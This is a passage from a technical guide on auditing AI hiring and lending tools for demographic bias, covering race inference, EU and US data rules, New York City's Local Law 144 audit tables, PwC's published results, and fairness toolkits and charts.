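Inference errors can hide a real disparity or exaggerate it. Suppose the screener recommends 50% of 4,000 white applicants and 35% of 1,000 Black applicants. An analyst who doesn't know the applicants' race labels each one as white or Black. In both invented cases below, the analyst labels 500 of the Black applicants correctly and the other 500 as white.

| | Recommended, labelled Black | Recommended, labelled white | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
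|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 350 of 1,000 (35.0%) | 2,000 of 4,000 (50.0%) | 15.0 | 0.70 |
| Errors unrelated to the recommendation | 300 of 750 (40.0%) | 2,050 of 4,250 (48.2%) | 8.2 | 0.83 |
| Errors related to where people live | 140 of 500 (28.0%) | 2,210 of 4,500 (49.1%) | 21.1 | 0.57 |

In the first case, the analyst also labels 250 white applicants Black. These random errors mix the two groups, so their results look more alike and the ratio rises above the four-fifths threshold. In the second case, the analyst recognises only the Black applicants who live in mostly Black areas. The screener recommends 28% of them, perhaps because it penalises long commutes, but 42% of Black applicants who live elsewhere. The analyst's rate for all Black applicants is therefore based only on the less successful half.

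In 2019, Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues studied how to measure racial gaps in US mortgage data, using location as the proxy for race. Assigning applicants to a race when its estimated probability passed a cut-off generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that varied strongly with the cut-off. Weighting applicants by those probabilities tended to understate it. An analyst should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, and compare inferred with self-reported race for applicants who gave both their location and their race.

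BISG has little use outside its original purpose. It can't estimate age or disability status, and the German office can't use the same method because Germany has no official table of ethnicity by surname. Even in the United States, employers shouldn't use it to decide how to treat any individual.

### Sensitive data under EU law

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and certain other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. Sex and age aren't on the list, so the vendor needs only an ordinary legal basis to use them in fairness tests. It needs an exception for ethnicity and most disability data. The vendor can't avoid the prohibition by inferring these characteristics, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 (C-184/20) that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic.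 Inferring Turkish origin from an applicant's surname would therefore also need an exception.

Explicit consent is one exception, but it is unreliable in hiring because an applicant who wants the job may not feel free to refuse. The AI Act provides another, which was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk systems. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 replaced that paragraph with a wider exception in Article 4a.

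Article 4a(1) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where "strictly necessary" for the bias detection and correction that Article 10 requires. Article 4a(2) extends this to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Under paragraph 2, they must be looking for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The employer can therefore now use this exception to run its own ethnicity test, but paragraph 2 doesn't require it to.

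The vendor can also use the exception before its high-risk duties start in December 2027. According to the regulation's ninth recital, the legal basis should be available early so that providers can prepare. Even if the screener isn't yet legally high-risk, paragraph 2 extends the exception to other AI systems on the same conditions.

National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, recommended a strict necessity test, a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. Under the final text, everyone who uses the exception must meet six conditions in addition to the GDPR's ordinary rules.

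| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What the employer could do |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively | Test made-up CVs first and record what they failed to show |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation | Replace names with codes and keep the labels out of the hiring system |
| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Name the analysts, bind them to confidentiality and log each access |
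| (d) No transmission, transfer or other access by other parties | Get the scores from the vendor, run the comparison in-house and share only totals |
| (e) Deletion once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is first | Set a deletion date before collecting anything |
| (f) Reasons in the GDPR records of processing | Explain why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data wouldn't do |

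Pairs of made-up CVs with German and Turkish names can show whether the model reacts to a name, but not how it treats real applicants whose schools, languages and careers also differ. To satisfy condition (a), the employer would need to record a reason of this kind.

Read literally, condition (d) makes independent audits awkward because it stops the employer from letting an outside auditor see the ethnicity labels, even on the employer's own computers. The auditor could write the test script for the employer's staff to run, but would then have to trust them to run it on the right data. Once the labels are deleted under condition (e), an inspector can't recalculate a result either. The employer should save the group totals, the script and a signed report before deleting the labels, and merge any group so small that the totals could identify someone.

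### US employers

Federal law generally lets an employer ask applicants about race and sex for monitoring, although a rejected applicant may cite the question as evidence of discrimination if a recruiter saw the answer. The Americans with Disabilities Act, however, bars most questions about disability before a job offer. Federal contractors used to invite applicants to disclose a disability on a standard form, but DLA Piper's *US federal* reports that contractors had to stop using it by 21 September 2026. An employer that wants to test for disability bias will probably need volunteers.

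The EEOC's July 2026 proposal to abolish the EEO-1 report would also end related reports from unions, state and local governments and public schools. It would remove "recordkeeping categorizations based on race and sex" but keep the general duty to preserve employment records. According to Reed Smith (2026), private employers would still generally have to keep personnel records for one year, and records relevant to a discrimination charge until the case ends. So an employer might have to keep a rejected applicant's CV without having recorded the applicant's race.

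The EEOC argues that compulsory racial classification without a specific complaint may be unconstitutional, and that the resulting figures may lead employers to correct imbalances by discriminating. It adds that an employer with balanced figures may wrongly conclude that it has complied with the law. The EEOC would still request demographic data when it investigates a charge, but if the employer never collected any, investigators would have to ask people long afterwards or infer their race.

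The planned rescission of the Uniform Guidelines matters more for the CV screener because it concerns applicants. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency has split the rescission into two parts. It plans to withdraw the advice on validating tests in November 2026, but it needs a separate proposal and public comment period to end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

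Some states are acting to preserve demographic reporting. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) describes a new Colorado law, HB 26-1207, that requires certain private employers with at least 100 workers to send EEO-1 data to the state from 1 July 2027, even if the federal report is eliminated. Paretti and colleagues advise employers to make any collection of demographic data voluntary and never to use the answers in an employment decision.

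### Lenders

Under Regulation B, by contrast, a lender may not ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies, according to the FDIC, which supervises many US banks. The largest exception covers mortgages. The CFPB says the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally requires the lenders it covers to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex for certain home loans. A bank may therefore have race data for its mortgage applicants but none for people who apply for a car loan or a credit card.

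Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) became common in fair-lending work because a lender can apply it to names and addresses it already has, without asking applicants for more information. The CFPB used it in its 2013 discrimination case against the car lender Ally.

Lenders can also ask applicants directly for demographic data to use in a self-test. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 rule, allows this as an exception to the ban it otherwise kept for non-mortgage credit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) contains a sample notice telling applicants that the lender wants the information to monitor its compliance, that they needn't provide it, and that it won't affect the decision. The lender can also warn applicants that if they don't provide the information, it will note it "by visual observation or surname". A lender that includes this warning could end up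 mixing applicants' answers with employees' guesses in its race data, so it should record the source of each label.

### What to record about the data

The audit file should describe the demographic data in enough detail for a reader to judge the comparison. In the draft below, the employer tests the screener for ethnic bias in Germany and racial bias in its US offices. All the figures are invented.

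| Item | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Voluntary form, separate from the application and completed before the decision | Same form, with the EEO-1 categories |
| Reason | Made-up CVs showed no reaction to names but couldn't test differences in schooling | Title VII defence and internal monitoring |
| Response rate | 168 of 300 applicants (56%) | 1,240 of 2,000 (62%): 634 of 960 recommended (66%) and 606 of 1,040 others (58%) |
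| Inference method | None | BISG for the 760 who didn't answer, with probabilities as weights |
| Error | 31 applicants of Turkish origin and 137 others; margin of error for the gap about 19 percentage points | For the 1,240 who answered, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 from their answers and 0.90 from BISG |
| Access controls | Two named analysts, with access logged; vendor receives totals only | Two named analysts, with access logged; recruiters have no access |
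| Deletion date | 31 March 2027, or earlier if the employer has corrected any bias | After the longest legal retention period, unless a charge or lawsuit is pending |

The German sample is too small to rule out a serious disparity. In the US sample, the gap is smaller when race and ethnicity are estimated with BISG than when they are taken from applicants' own answers, so BISG may also understate the gap among the 760 people who didn't answer.

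The employer should store the German and US labels separately, because a single global deletion schedule would probably break either the EU or the US rule. Article 4a requires the employer to delete the German labels promptly, but National Law Review warns that a US employer that discards demographic records may face a claim that it destroyed evidence.

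## Calculating and publishing a bias audit table

With demographic labels, an employer can calculate selection rates by group and put them in a table. New York City specifies what the table must contain. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The formulas come from a 2023 rule of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP).

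### Whom the law covers

The rule covers only tools for which a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the rule defines as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If recruiters in the New York office give the CV screener's recommendation the same weight as a work sample, the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply. Employers make this judgement themselves, and decision logs would be the best evidence for it.

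According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, fully remote jobs associated with such an office, and employment agencies in the city. It applies to screening at any stage, but not to searching a CV database for people to invite to apply. The employer is responsible for ensuring that an audit took place, even if the vendor arranged it.

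The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. A state audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). However, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner.

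### The formulas and the categories

For a tool that selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. A tool that only gives scores has no selections to count, so the auditor uses a scoring rate instead:

1. Find the median score of all applicants together.
2. For each group, calculate the share of applicants who scored above the median.
3. Divide each group's share by the highest group's share.

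In the city's example, an employer scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82.

The median makes different tools comparable, but few employers use it as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rates are equal and the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio at the real cut-off is 0.33. An employer that knows its cut-off should calculate both ratios.

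The auditor makes the comparison by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories come from the federal EEO-1 report, which has two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups: white, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Native American (including Alaska Natives), Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians) and people of more than one race. A complete table therefore has 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 rows. It does not cover age or disability. If the EEOC abolishes the EEO-1 report, as it has proposed, the city will probably have to write the categories into its own rule.

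The combined rows can show a gap that doesn't appear in the others. In the city's example of a CV screener, the impact ratio is 0.979 for women and 0.95 for Asian applicants, but 0.877 for Asian women.

They also let readers check the arithmetic, and the city's own example fails that check. The race rows show 204 selections among 408 Hispanic applicants, while the combined rows show 172 among 395. Missing information on sex could explain the 13 extra applicants in the race rows, but not the 32 extra selections. Using the combined figures, the ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of the published 0.97.

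### Small groups and the missing pass mark

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must give the reason for the exclusion, the group's number of applicants, and its selection or scoring rate. Excluding a small group might be sensible because a single selection can change its ratio substantially. In the same example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The city's scoring example includes groups of only four people, and JD Supra advises caution about any ratio based on so few.

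*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2024) calls on the city to abolish the exclusion. Both authors work for Eticas, a company that sells software for these audits. They use census figures to show that Native American and Pacific Islander residents each make up well under 2% of the city's population, so auditors can routinely exclude some of the people the law is meant to protect. The threshold is also a poor guide to reliability because it depends on a group's share of applications rather than its size. In an audit of 80,000 applications, a group of 1,500 could be excluded even though its selection rate would have a margin of error of only about two percentage points. Publishing every ratio with its count, and a warning where the count is small, would be better.

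Neither the law nor the rule sets a pass mark. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the law, although Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe it as relying on the four-fifths rule. DCWP confirms that the law requires no particular action on the results, though the employer must still obey federal, state and city laws against discrimination.

### Which data to use and what to post

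The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning data that employers collected while using the tool to assess candidates. Several employers can pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Any other data count as test data. The auditor may use them only if there isn't enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, and DCWP lets the auditor interpret that phrase. An agency with only six months of data, for example, may use test data or pool its data with others. DCWP sets no standards for test data. It also doesn't limit the age or region of historical data, although the audit should explain any restriction. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend using only the last 12 months of data from hiring relevant to New York.

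DCWP prohibits auditors from using inferred demographic data. The employer in the running example could use BISG in an internal test, but in a New York audit it would have to count applicants as unknown if they didn't state their race.

Before it uses the tool, the employer must post the following in the employment section of its website, or link to it from there:

- the date of the latest audit and the date the employer began using the tool
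- the source of the data and an explanation of them
- the number of people whose category is unknown
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each category.

The employer has to keep this information online for at least six months after it last uses the tool for an employment decision. Only the summary is public, so a reader usually can't check anything it leaves out.

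### PwC's table of May 2026

The accounting and consulting firm PwC (2026) published a table large enough to show what such an audit can establish. An independent entity completed the audit on 21 May 2026 for a tool that PwC planned to introduce no earlier than 17 June. The data are from applications between June 2025 and April 2026.

| Group | Selected, of all applications | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
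|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 41,972 of 53,448 | 78.53% | 1.00 |
| Women | 25,627 of 33,578 | 76.32% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 29,312 of 41,715 | 70.27% | 0.81 |
| Hispanic | 5,357 of 6,674 | 80.27% | 0.93 |
| Black | 5,450 of 6,550 | 83.21% | 0.97 |
| White | 21,081 of 24,464 | 86.17% | 1.00 |
| Two or more races | 3,410 of 3,955 | 86.22% | 1.00 |

The lowest ratio is for Asian applicants, who submitted half of the applications with a known race. Their selection rate is 29,312 / 41,715 = 70.27%. Dividing this by 86.22%, the rate for applicants of two or more races, gives 0.81. The combined rows show the same ratio for Asian men and Asian women.

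That ratio is close to the four-fifths threshold. A ratio of exactly 0.8 would require a selection rate of 0.8 × 86.22% = 68.98%, or about 28,773 selections. With 539 fewer selections, about 1.3% of all Asian applications, the ratio would have fallen below 0.8. Readers who see only the ratio might take 0.81 for a pass and 0.79 for a failure, though the difference would hardly matter to the applicants.

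PwC published the table while disputing that the law applies to its use of the tool. It calls its data "historic" because it had not yet deployed the tool. The city defines historical data as data from the use of a tool, so these are probably test data, which the rule allows before first use. PwC doesn't explain whether the new tool produced the outcomes by assessing old applications or whether they came from its previous screening process. If they came from the previous process, the table would reveal little about the tool.

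Two of the city's categories, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and Native American or Alaska Native, are missing because PwC had no data for them. The table also has no row for women of two or more races. The other rows leave at most 1,435 applications for this group, about 1.7% of those with a known race, so the auditor may have used the 2% exclusion. If so, the summary should have given the reason for the exclusion and the group's figures.

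### Could the gap be due to chance?

An impact ratio doesn't take account of how many people were in each group. A two-proportion test does, by comparing the gap between two selection rates with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. For PwC's white and Asian applicants, the gap is 0.8617 − 0.7027 = 0.1590 and the standard error is 0.0034, so z is about 46. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court suggested that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations is reason to doubt that chance explains it.

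The test and the ratio can point in different directions, as these comparisons from PwC's table and the city's two examples show.

| Comparison | Ratio of the two rates | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| City's CV screener, women and men | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| City's "culture fit" tool, white and Hispanic applicants | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| PwC, women and men | 0.97 | 7.6 |
| PwC, Asian and white applicants | 0.82 | 46 |

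The lowest ratio in the table comes from 40 white and 28 Hispanic applicants, so it is far weaker evidence of a lasting difference than PwC's ratio of 0.97 for women. But a significance test can make a trivial gap look important if the sample is large enough. Readers therefore need both the size of the gap and the test result.

The test assumes that each outcome is independent, but PwC counted applications, and one person may have submitted several. If every applicant had applied four times with the same result each time, the figure would halve to about 23, which would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

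Ruling out chance doesn't prove discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 90% of all applicants for audit jobs and 60% of all applicants for technology jobs, whatever their race. If a third of Asian applicants and 87% of white applicants apply for the audit jobs, the overall rates are 70% and 86%. That is very close to PwC's gap, even though the tool selects both groups at the same rate within each job. PwC doesn't break its results down by job, so differences in where people apply could explain its gap. Even if the gap exists within each job, the tool may be measuring something the work requires. But an employer with a gap of this size should find out why it exists before using the tool.

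### How much could missing data change the ratio?

Applicants who don't state their race drop out of the race rows, and they may have fared differently from the rest. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), calculate how far the published ratio could be wrong. They assume that all the applicants with missing data belong to one group, then consider the two extremes, in which the tool selected none of them or all of them. If a group has a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have missing data, the group's true selection rate (SR) lies within these bounds:

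s / (a + x) ≤ SR ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Dividing both bounds by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

PwC doesn't publish the number of applications with missing data, although the city's rule requires it, but a reader can work out a minimum. The sex rows cover 87,026 applications and the race rows cover 83,358, so at least 3,668 of the analysed applications lack race data. If all 3,668 belonged to the Asian group, that group's rate would be between 29,312 / 45,383 = 64.6%, with none of them added to the numerator, and 32,980 / 45,383 = 72.7%, with all of them added. The impact ratio could therefore range from about 0.75 to 0.84.

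PwC's selection counts narrow this range. The sex rows total 67,599 selections and the race rows 64,610, which suggests that about 2,989 of the 3,668 applications without race data were selected.

| Assumption about the 3,668 applications | Impact ratio for Asian applicants |
|---|---|
| All Asian, with any number selected | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Half Asian, as among the other applications, with any number selected | 0.78 to 0.83 |
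| All Asian, with 2,989 selected | 0.83 |
| Only the 679 unsuccessful ones Asian | 0.80 |

The last two figures are slightly approximate because at least 235 applications have a known race but no known sex. Correcting for these doesn't change either ratio at two decimal places. All four rows hold the other groups' selection rates constant. The ratio could still fall to 0.75 if the 679 unsuccessful applicants were all Asian and the 2,989 successful ones all belonged to the group of two or more races, but that is very unlikely. The ratio would therefore probably not be far below 0.8 if the missing race data were known.

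The records PwC removed are harder to assess. PwC started with 95,715 records and took out incomplete applications and those flagged for manual review. Together with any applications of unknown sex, these account for the 8,689 records missing from the sex rows. If the tool sent Asian applicants to manual review more often than white applicants, the table would not show it.

### What 116 published audits contained

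Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, tried to find every audit that employers and vendors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Each audit concerned one tool for one job or set of jobs. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no central collection of audits. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, so many employers may have published nothing, and the sample may not represent hiring tools in general.

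In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure overstates the problem, because a full table has many rows and some of them cover very few people. When the researchers analysed each tool's results separately by sex, by race and by the two combined, 23% of these sets contained a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favoured white applicants over a non-white group by enough to breach the four-fifths rule, and the rest showed no clear pattern. The researchers also cite an earlier study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, which covered 13 reports and found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8.

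Missing data made even these results uncertain. Some applicants' race or sex was unknown in 83% of the audits, and in several audits the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. For audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds as in the PwC example, and the lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This is an extreme case, since the same unknown applicants can't all be Asian in one row and all Black in the next. Under the milder assumption that race and sex were distributed the same way among unknown and known applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages include ratios that could be below 0.8 but may not be. The researchers recommend that auditors also calculate selection rates for applicants with unknown demographics, which can narrow the bounds considerably.

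The data behind many tables were also weak. Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data, while the researchers couldn't identify the type in the remaining 9%. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the table didn't measure how the tool treats people. In another, the test data gave exactly the same selection rate for every group.

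When audits pooled data from several employers, readers often couldn't tell how much of it, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, and Gerchick and colleagues think these probably came from the same underlying analyses. Sharing results may be lawful, but if the four companies used different cut-offs, a shared table could hide bias at one of them.

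The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so an impact ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, because the auditor had used a different comparison group. There can be a good reason to do so, since the most selected group may be very small. In the city's scoring example, one of the groups with the highest scoring rate consists of four Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have risen from 75% to 100%, and the ratio for white women would have fallen from 0.53 to 0.40 without any change in their own scores. An auditor who prefers a larger comparison group should publish that ratio beside the one the city requires.

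Being selected was not the preferred result for two tools, which looked for plagiarism and analysed images in online tests. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of impact ratios. A table for such a tool needs a note stating which outcome is favourable.

Comparing audits over time was difficult. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024, and some employers or auditors posted the new report at the same web address, overwriting the old one. Eighty-six percent of the audits omitted the date of first use, which the city requires, and 62% didn't identify the job. Some of the later reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier ones.

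Some auditors and vendors still drew confident conclusions. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographics were unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws. For publication, they recommend a central public collection of audits, permanent copies of old ones, and a standard machine-readable format. To improve the tests, they recommend covering more protected attributes, giving auditors more access to the system, examining missing data, and measuring gaps at the cut-offs employers actually use. They also call for guidelines on when an auditor can declare a pass, disclosure of who in the company reviews the results, and real enforcement.

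### A checklist for a sound table

An employer can satisfy the city's rule and still publish a table that few readers can interpret. The additional items below mostly use data the auditor already has.

| What the table should include | Does the city require it? |
|---|---|
| Date of the audit and date of first use | Yes |
| Name of the auditor, version of the tool, job and cut-off | No |
| Source of the data and an explanation of them | Yes |
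| Whether the audited tool produced the outcomes, and how much of the data came from this employer | Not in these terms |
| Which outcome is favourable | No |
| Applicants, rates and impact ratios for every category, with a reason for each exclusion | Yes |
| Number of people with unknown sex or race | Yes |
| Selection rate of those people, separately for unknown sex and unknown race | No |
| An explanation of any difference between the totals of the sex, race and combined rows | No |
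| Records removed before the analysis, by group and reason | No |
| Size of the main gaps in percentage points and in standard errors | No |
| Range of each main ratio after allowing for missing data | No |
| Results for each job, and at the cut-off the employer uses | No |
| Earlier tables, each at its own permanent web address | No |

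## Exporting fairness charts from software toolkits

New York's rule requires a table, and none of the other rules covered so far seems to require a particular chart of fairness results. Annex IV requires photographs or illustrations, but only to show the external features, markings and internal layout of products that contain an AI system. An inspector who wants to know how the CV screener treats women will look for a dated, signed test report. A chart can make a pattern in that report easier to see, but it is only supporting evidence, and the vendor still has to keep the figures behind it.

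Lenders have had similar freedom. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Some interviewees used impact ratios, and some used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Interviewees said regulators had given no concrete guidance on metrics, and one engineer thought any reasonable method would do. An organisation can therefore choose its own software and charts, but it has to be able to explain them.

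### What the main tools produce

Fairlearn, the open-source toolkit in the vendor's draft documentation, measures fairness with MetricFrame. The analyst supplies the model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and MetricFrame returns a table with one row per group. Fairlearn's *Plotting* shows how to turn the table into bar charts and save them as PNG images. The analyst can also save the table as a CSV file for use in a spreadsheet. Fairlearn's *Saving and loading MetricFrame* describes a third option, a Python format called pickle. Pickle is a poor choice for an auditor because opening a pickle file can run hidden code and a later version of the software may fail to read it.

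IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) offers a wide range of fairness measures. According to its documentation, it can output each value as text with a brief explanation or as JSON, which other programs can read. Aequitas focuses on auditing and reporting, and compares each group with a reference group.

Fairlearn and AIF360 calculate the selection-rate ratio differently. Fairlearn divides the lowest selection rate by the highest and returns one number, however many groups there are. AIF360 divides the rate of the group that the user marks as disadvantaged by the rate of the comparison group. In the CV screener's test, Fairlearn gives 0.979. AIF360 gives 0.979 if the user marks women as disadvantaged, but 1.021 if the user marks men. The file should therefore state which group's rate is the numerator. A New York audit needs a ratio for every category, so the employer would have to work from Fairlearn's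 table of rates instead of its single ratio.

Microsoft announced in November 2022 that its Responsible AI dashboard was generally available in its Azure cloud service. The dashboard can compare groups, explain predictions, show where a model makes most of its errors, and test how changing an input would alter a result. Microsoft's *Use Responsible AI scorecard (preview) in Azure Machine Learning* describes a PDF report based on the dashboard and suggests using it in audit reviews. The PDF is the closest of these exports to a finished document, but Microsoft labels it a preview and offers no service-level agreement for it. The developer configures what goes into the PDF, so an auditor should ask for the settings and the underlying figures.

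Amazon Web Services (AWS) closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will not add new features, according to its notice *Clarify availability change*. The notice advises customers who leave to calculate the same measures with Python libraries, since the formulas are public, and to keep their old output if they need it for an audit. A vendor that switches should run both methods once on the same data and file the comparison, so that an auditor who later sees a measure change can tell whether the new code caused it.

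AWS's *Analysis Results* describes Clarify's output as a JSON file of measures, a notebook for drawing charts, and a CSV file of estimates of how much each input contributed to individual predictions. The JSON file gives each measure's name, description and value, but no interval or sample size. In AWS's example, the results are for group "0" of the attribute "Gender", and only someone who knows how the customer coded the data can tell whether that means women. The example also has a class imbalance of 0.6, which means that one group is four times as large as the other, but doesn't show whether the groups contain 40 and 10 people or 40,000 and 10,000.

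| Tool | Measures | Intervals | Exports | Model and data version in the export | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Selection, error and accuracy rates by group, or the user's own measure | Optional, by resampling | Table, pickle file, PNG chart | User must add them | Version 0.14.0, 8 June 2026 |
| AIF360 | Broad catalogue | None built in | Text, JSON | User must add them | Version 0.6.1, 8 April 2024 |
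| Aequitas | Group rates, and disparities from a reference group | Significance tests instead | Tables and charts | User must add them | Version 1.1.0, 3 February 2026 |
| Microsoft dashboard and scorecard | Performance and fairness by group, with explanations | Check in the PDF itself | Interactive dashboard, PDF | Depends on the developer's settings | Scorecard in preview |
| SageMaker Clarify | Bias measures before and after training | None in the JSON format | JSON, notebook, CSV | No such fields in the JSON format | Closed to new customers |

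The release dates come from Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* as of June 2026. The FAQ also lists Google's What-If Tool, an interactive viewer last released in October 2021.

Many open-source fairness tools are no longer maintained. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 fairness projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A statistical model trained on other projects classed 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, though some individual labels may be wrong. The study also found that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years. Projects from companies and other non-academic organisations were generally the most stable. Two active projects, Microsoft's toolbox and Aequitas, each took more than 200 days on average to resolve a reported issue. A vendor that finds an error in a toolkit's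 formula may therefore have to fix it without the toolkit's developers, and should record the correction.

### Which chart answers which question

| Chart | Question it answers | What to show with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by group | Does the model recommend some groups more often than others? | Number of applicants in each group |
| Error rates by group | Does it reject qualified people, or recommend unqualified ones, more often in some groups? | Who decided which applicants were qualified |
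| Calibration curves | Does the same score mean the same chance of being qualified in every group? | Number of applicants in each score band |
| Accuracy against disparity | Which other models could the vendor have chosen? | Every candidate, with the chosen one marked |
| Disparity over time | Has the gap changed? | Intervals, and the dates of new releases and cut-offs |

Fairlearn warns that its software sets a bar chart's vertical axis automatically, which can mislead, and shows how to set the range manually. The screener recommended 48% of men and 47% of women, but on an axis from 46% to 49%, the men's bar would be twice as tall as the women's. An axis from 0% to 100% is right for those rates. If the model selects 2% of men and 1% of women for a job, however, the same axis would make it hard to see that women are half as likely to be selected, so the impact ratio should appear beside the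 bars.

To draw a calibration curve for each group, the analyst sorts the group's applicants into bands by score and plots the share of each band that was qualified against the band's average score. If the curve for women lies below the curve for men, a woman with a given score is less likely to be qualified than a man with the same score. The running example gives a rough version of this check, with only two bands. On the invented figures for qualified applicants, 560 of the 667 recommended men (84%) were qualified, compared with 420 of the 555 recommended women (76%).

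One bank in the study by Black and colleagues relied on a similar comparison. It checked the model's predicted default rates for groups such as black and white borrowers against their historic rates, and treated the model as low-risk if it didn't worsen the difference. This can show that the predictions are realistic, but not that the lender needs a model with that disparity, because another model might predict defaults equally well and reject fewer black applicants.

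Fairlearn has a function that draws a scatter plot of candidate models. Each of the vendor's 40 candidates would be a dot, with its accuracy on one axis and the gap between men's and women's selection rates on the other. A reader could then see how much accuracy the vendor gave up for a smaller gap and whether it passed over a less discriminatory alternative.

The plot shows only the models that someone trained. Most of the lenders' staff interviewed searched for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining, while a few built thousands of candidates and chose the fairest model whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. A plot from a search that only removes single inputs is weak evidence that no better model existed.

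People can also disagree about what the accuracy axis should measure. Lenders used plain accuracy, two statistical measures of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones, and forecasts of money lost. One interviewee said some modellers would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on one of these measures because the original scored 0.50. The vendor should choose the measure, and decide how much worse a score it will accept, before it sees the chart.

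A chart of disparity over time can show whether a gap appeared after a new release or a change in who applies, but monthly points are often too noisy for this. If 100 men and 100 women apply each month and the model's true selection rate is 50% for both, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance in roughly one month in nine. Plotting quarterly points, or an interval around each monthly point, would prevent some false alarms.

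Fairlearn also recommends checking whether users have changed how they use a model. If recruiters start to override fewer recommendations, different people will get interviews while the model's own selection rates stay the same. The employer should therefore plot the ratio for recommendations and the ratio for actual interviews. AWS's service for scheduled checks of this kind is also closed to new customers, according to its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*.

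### How precise is an impact ratio?

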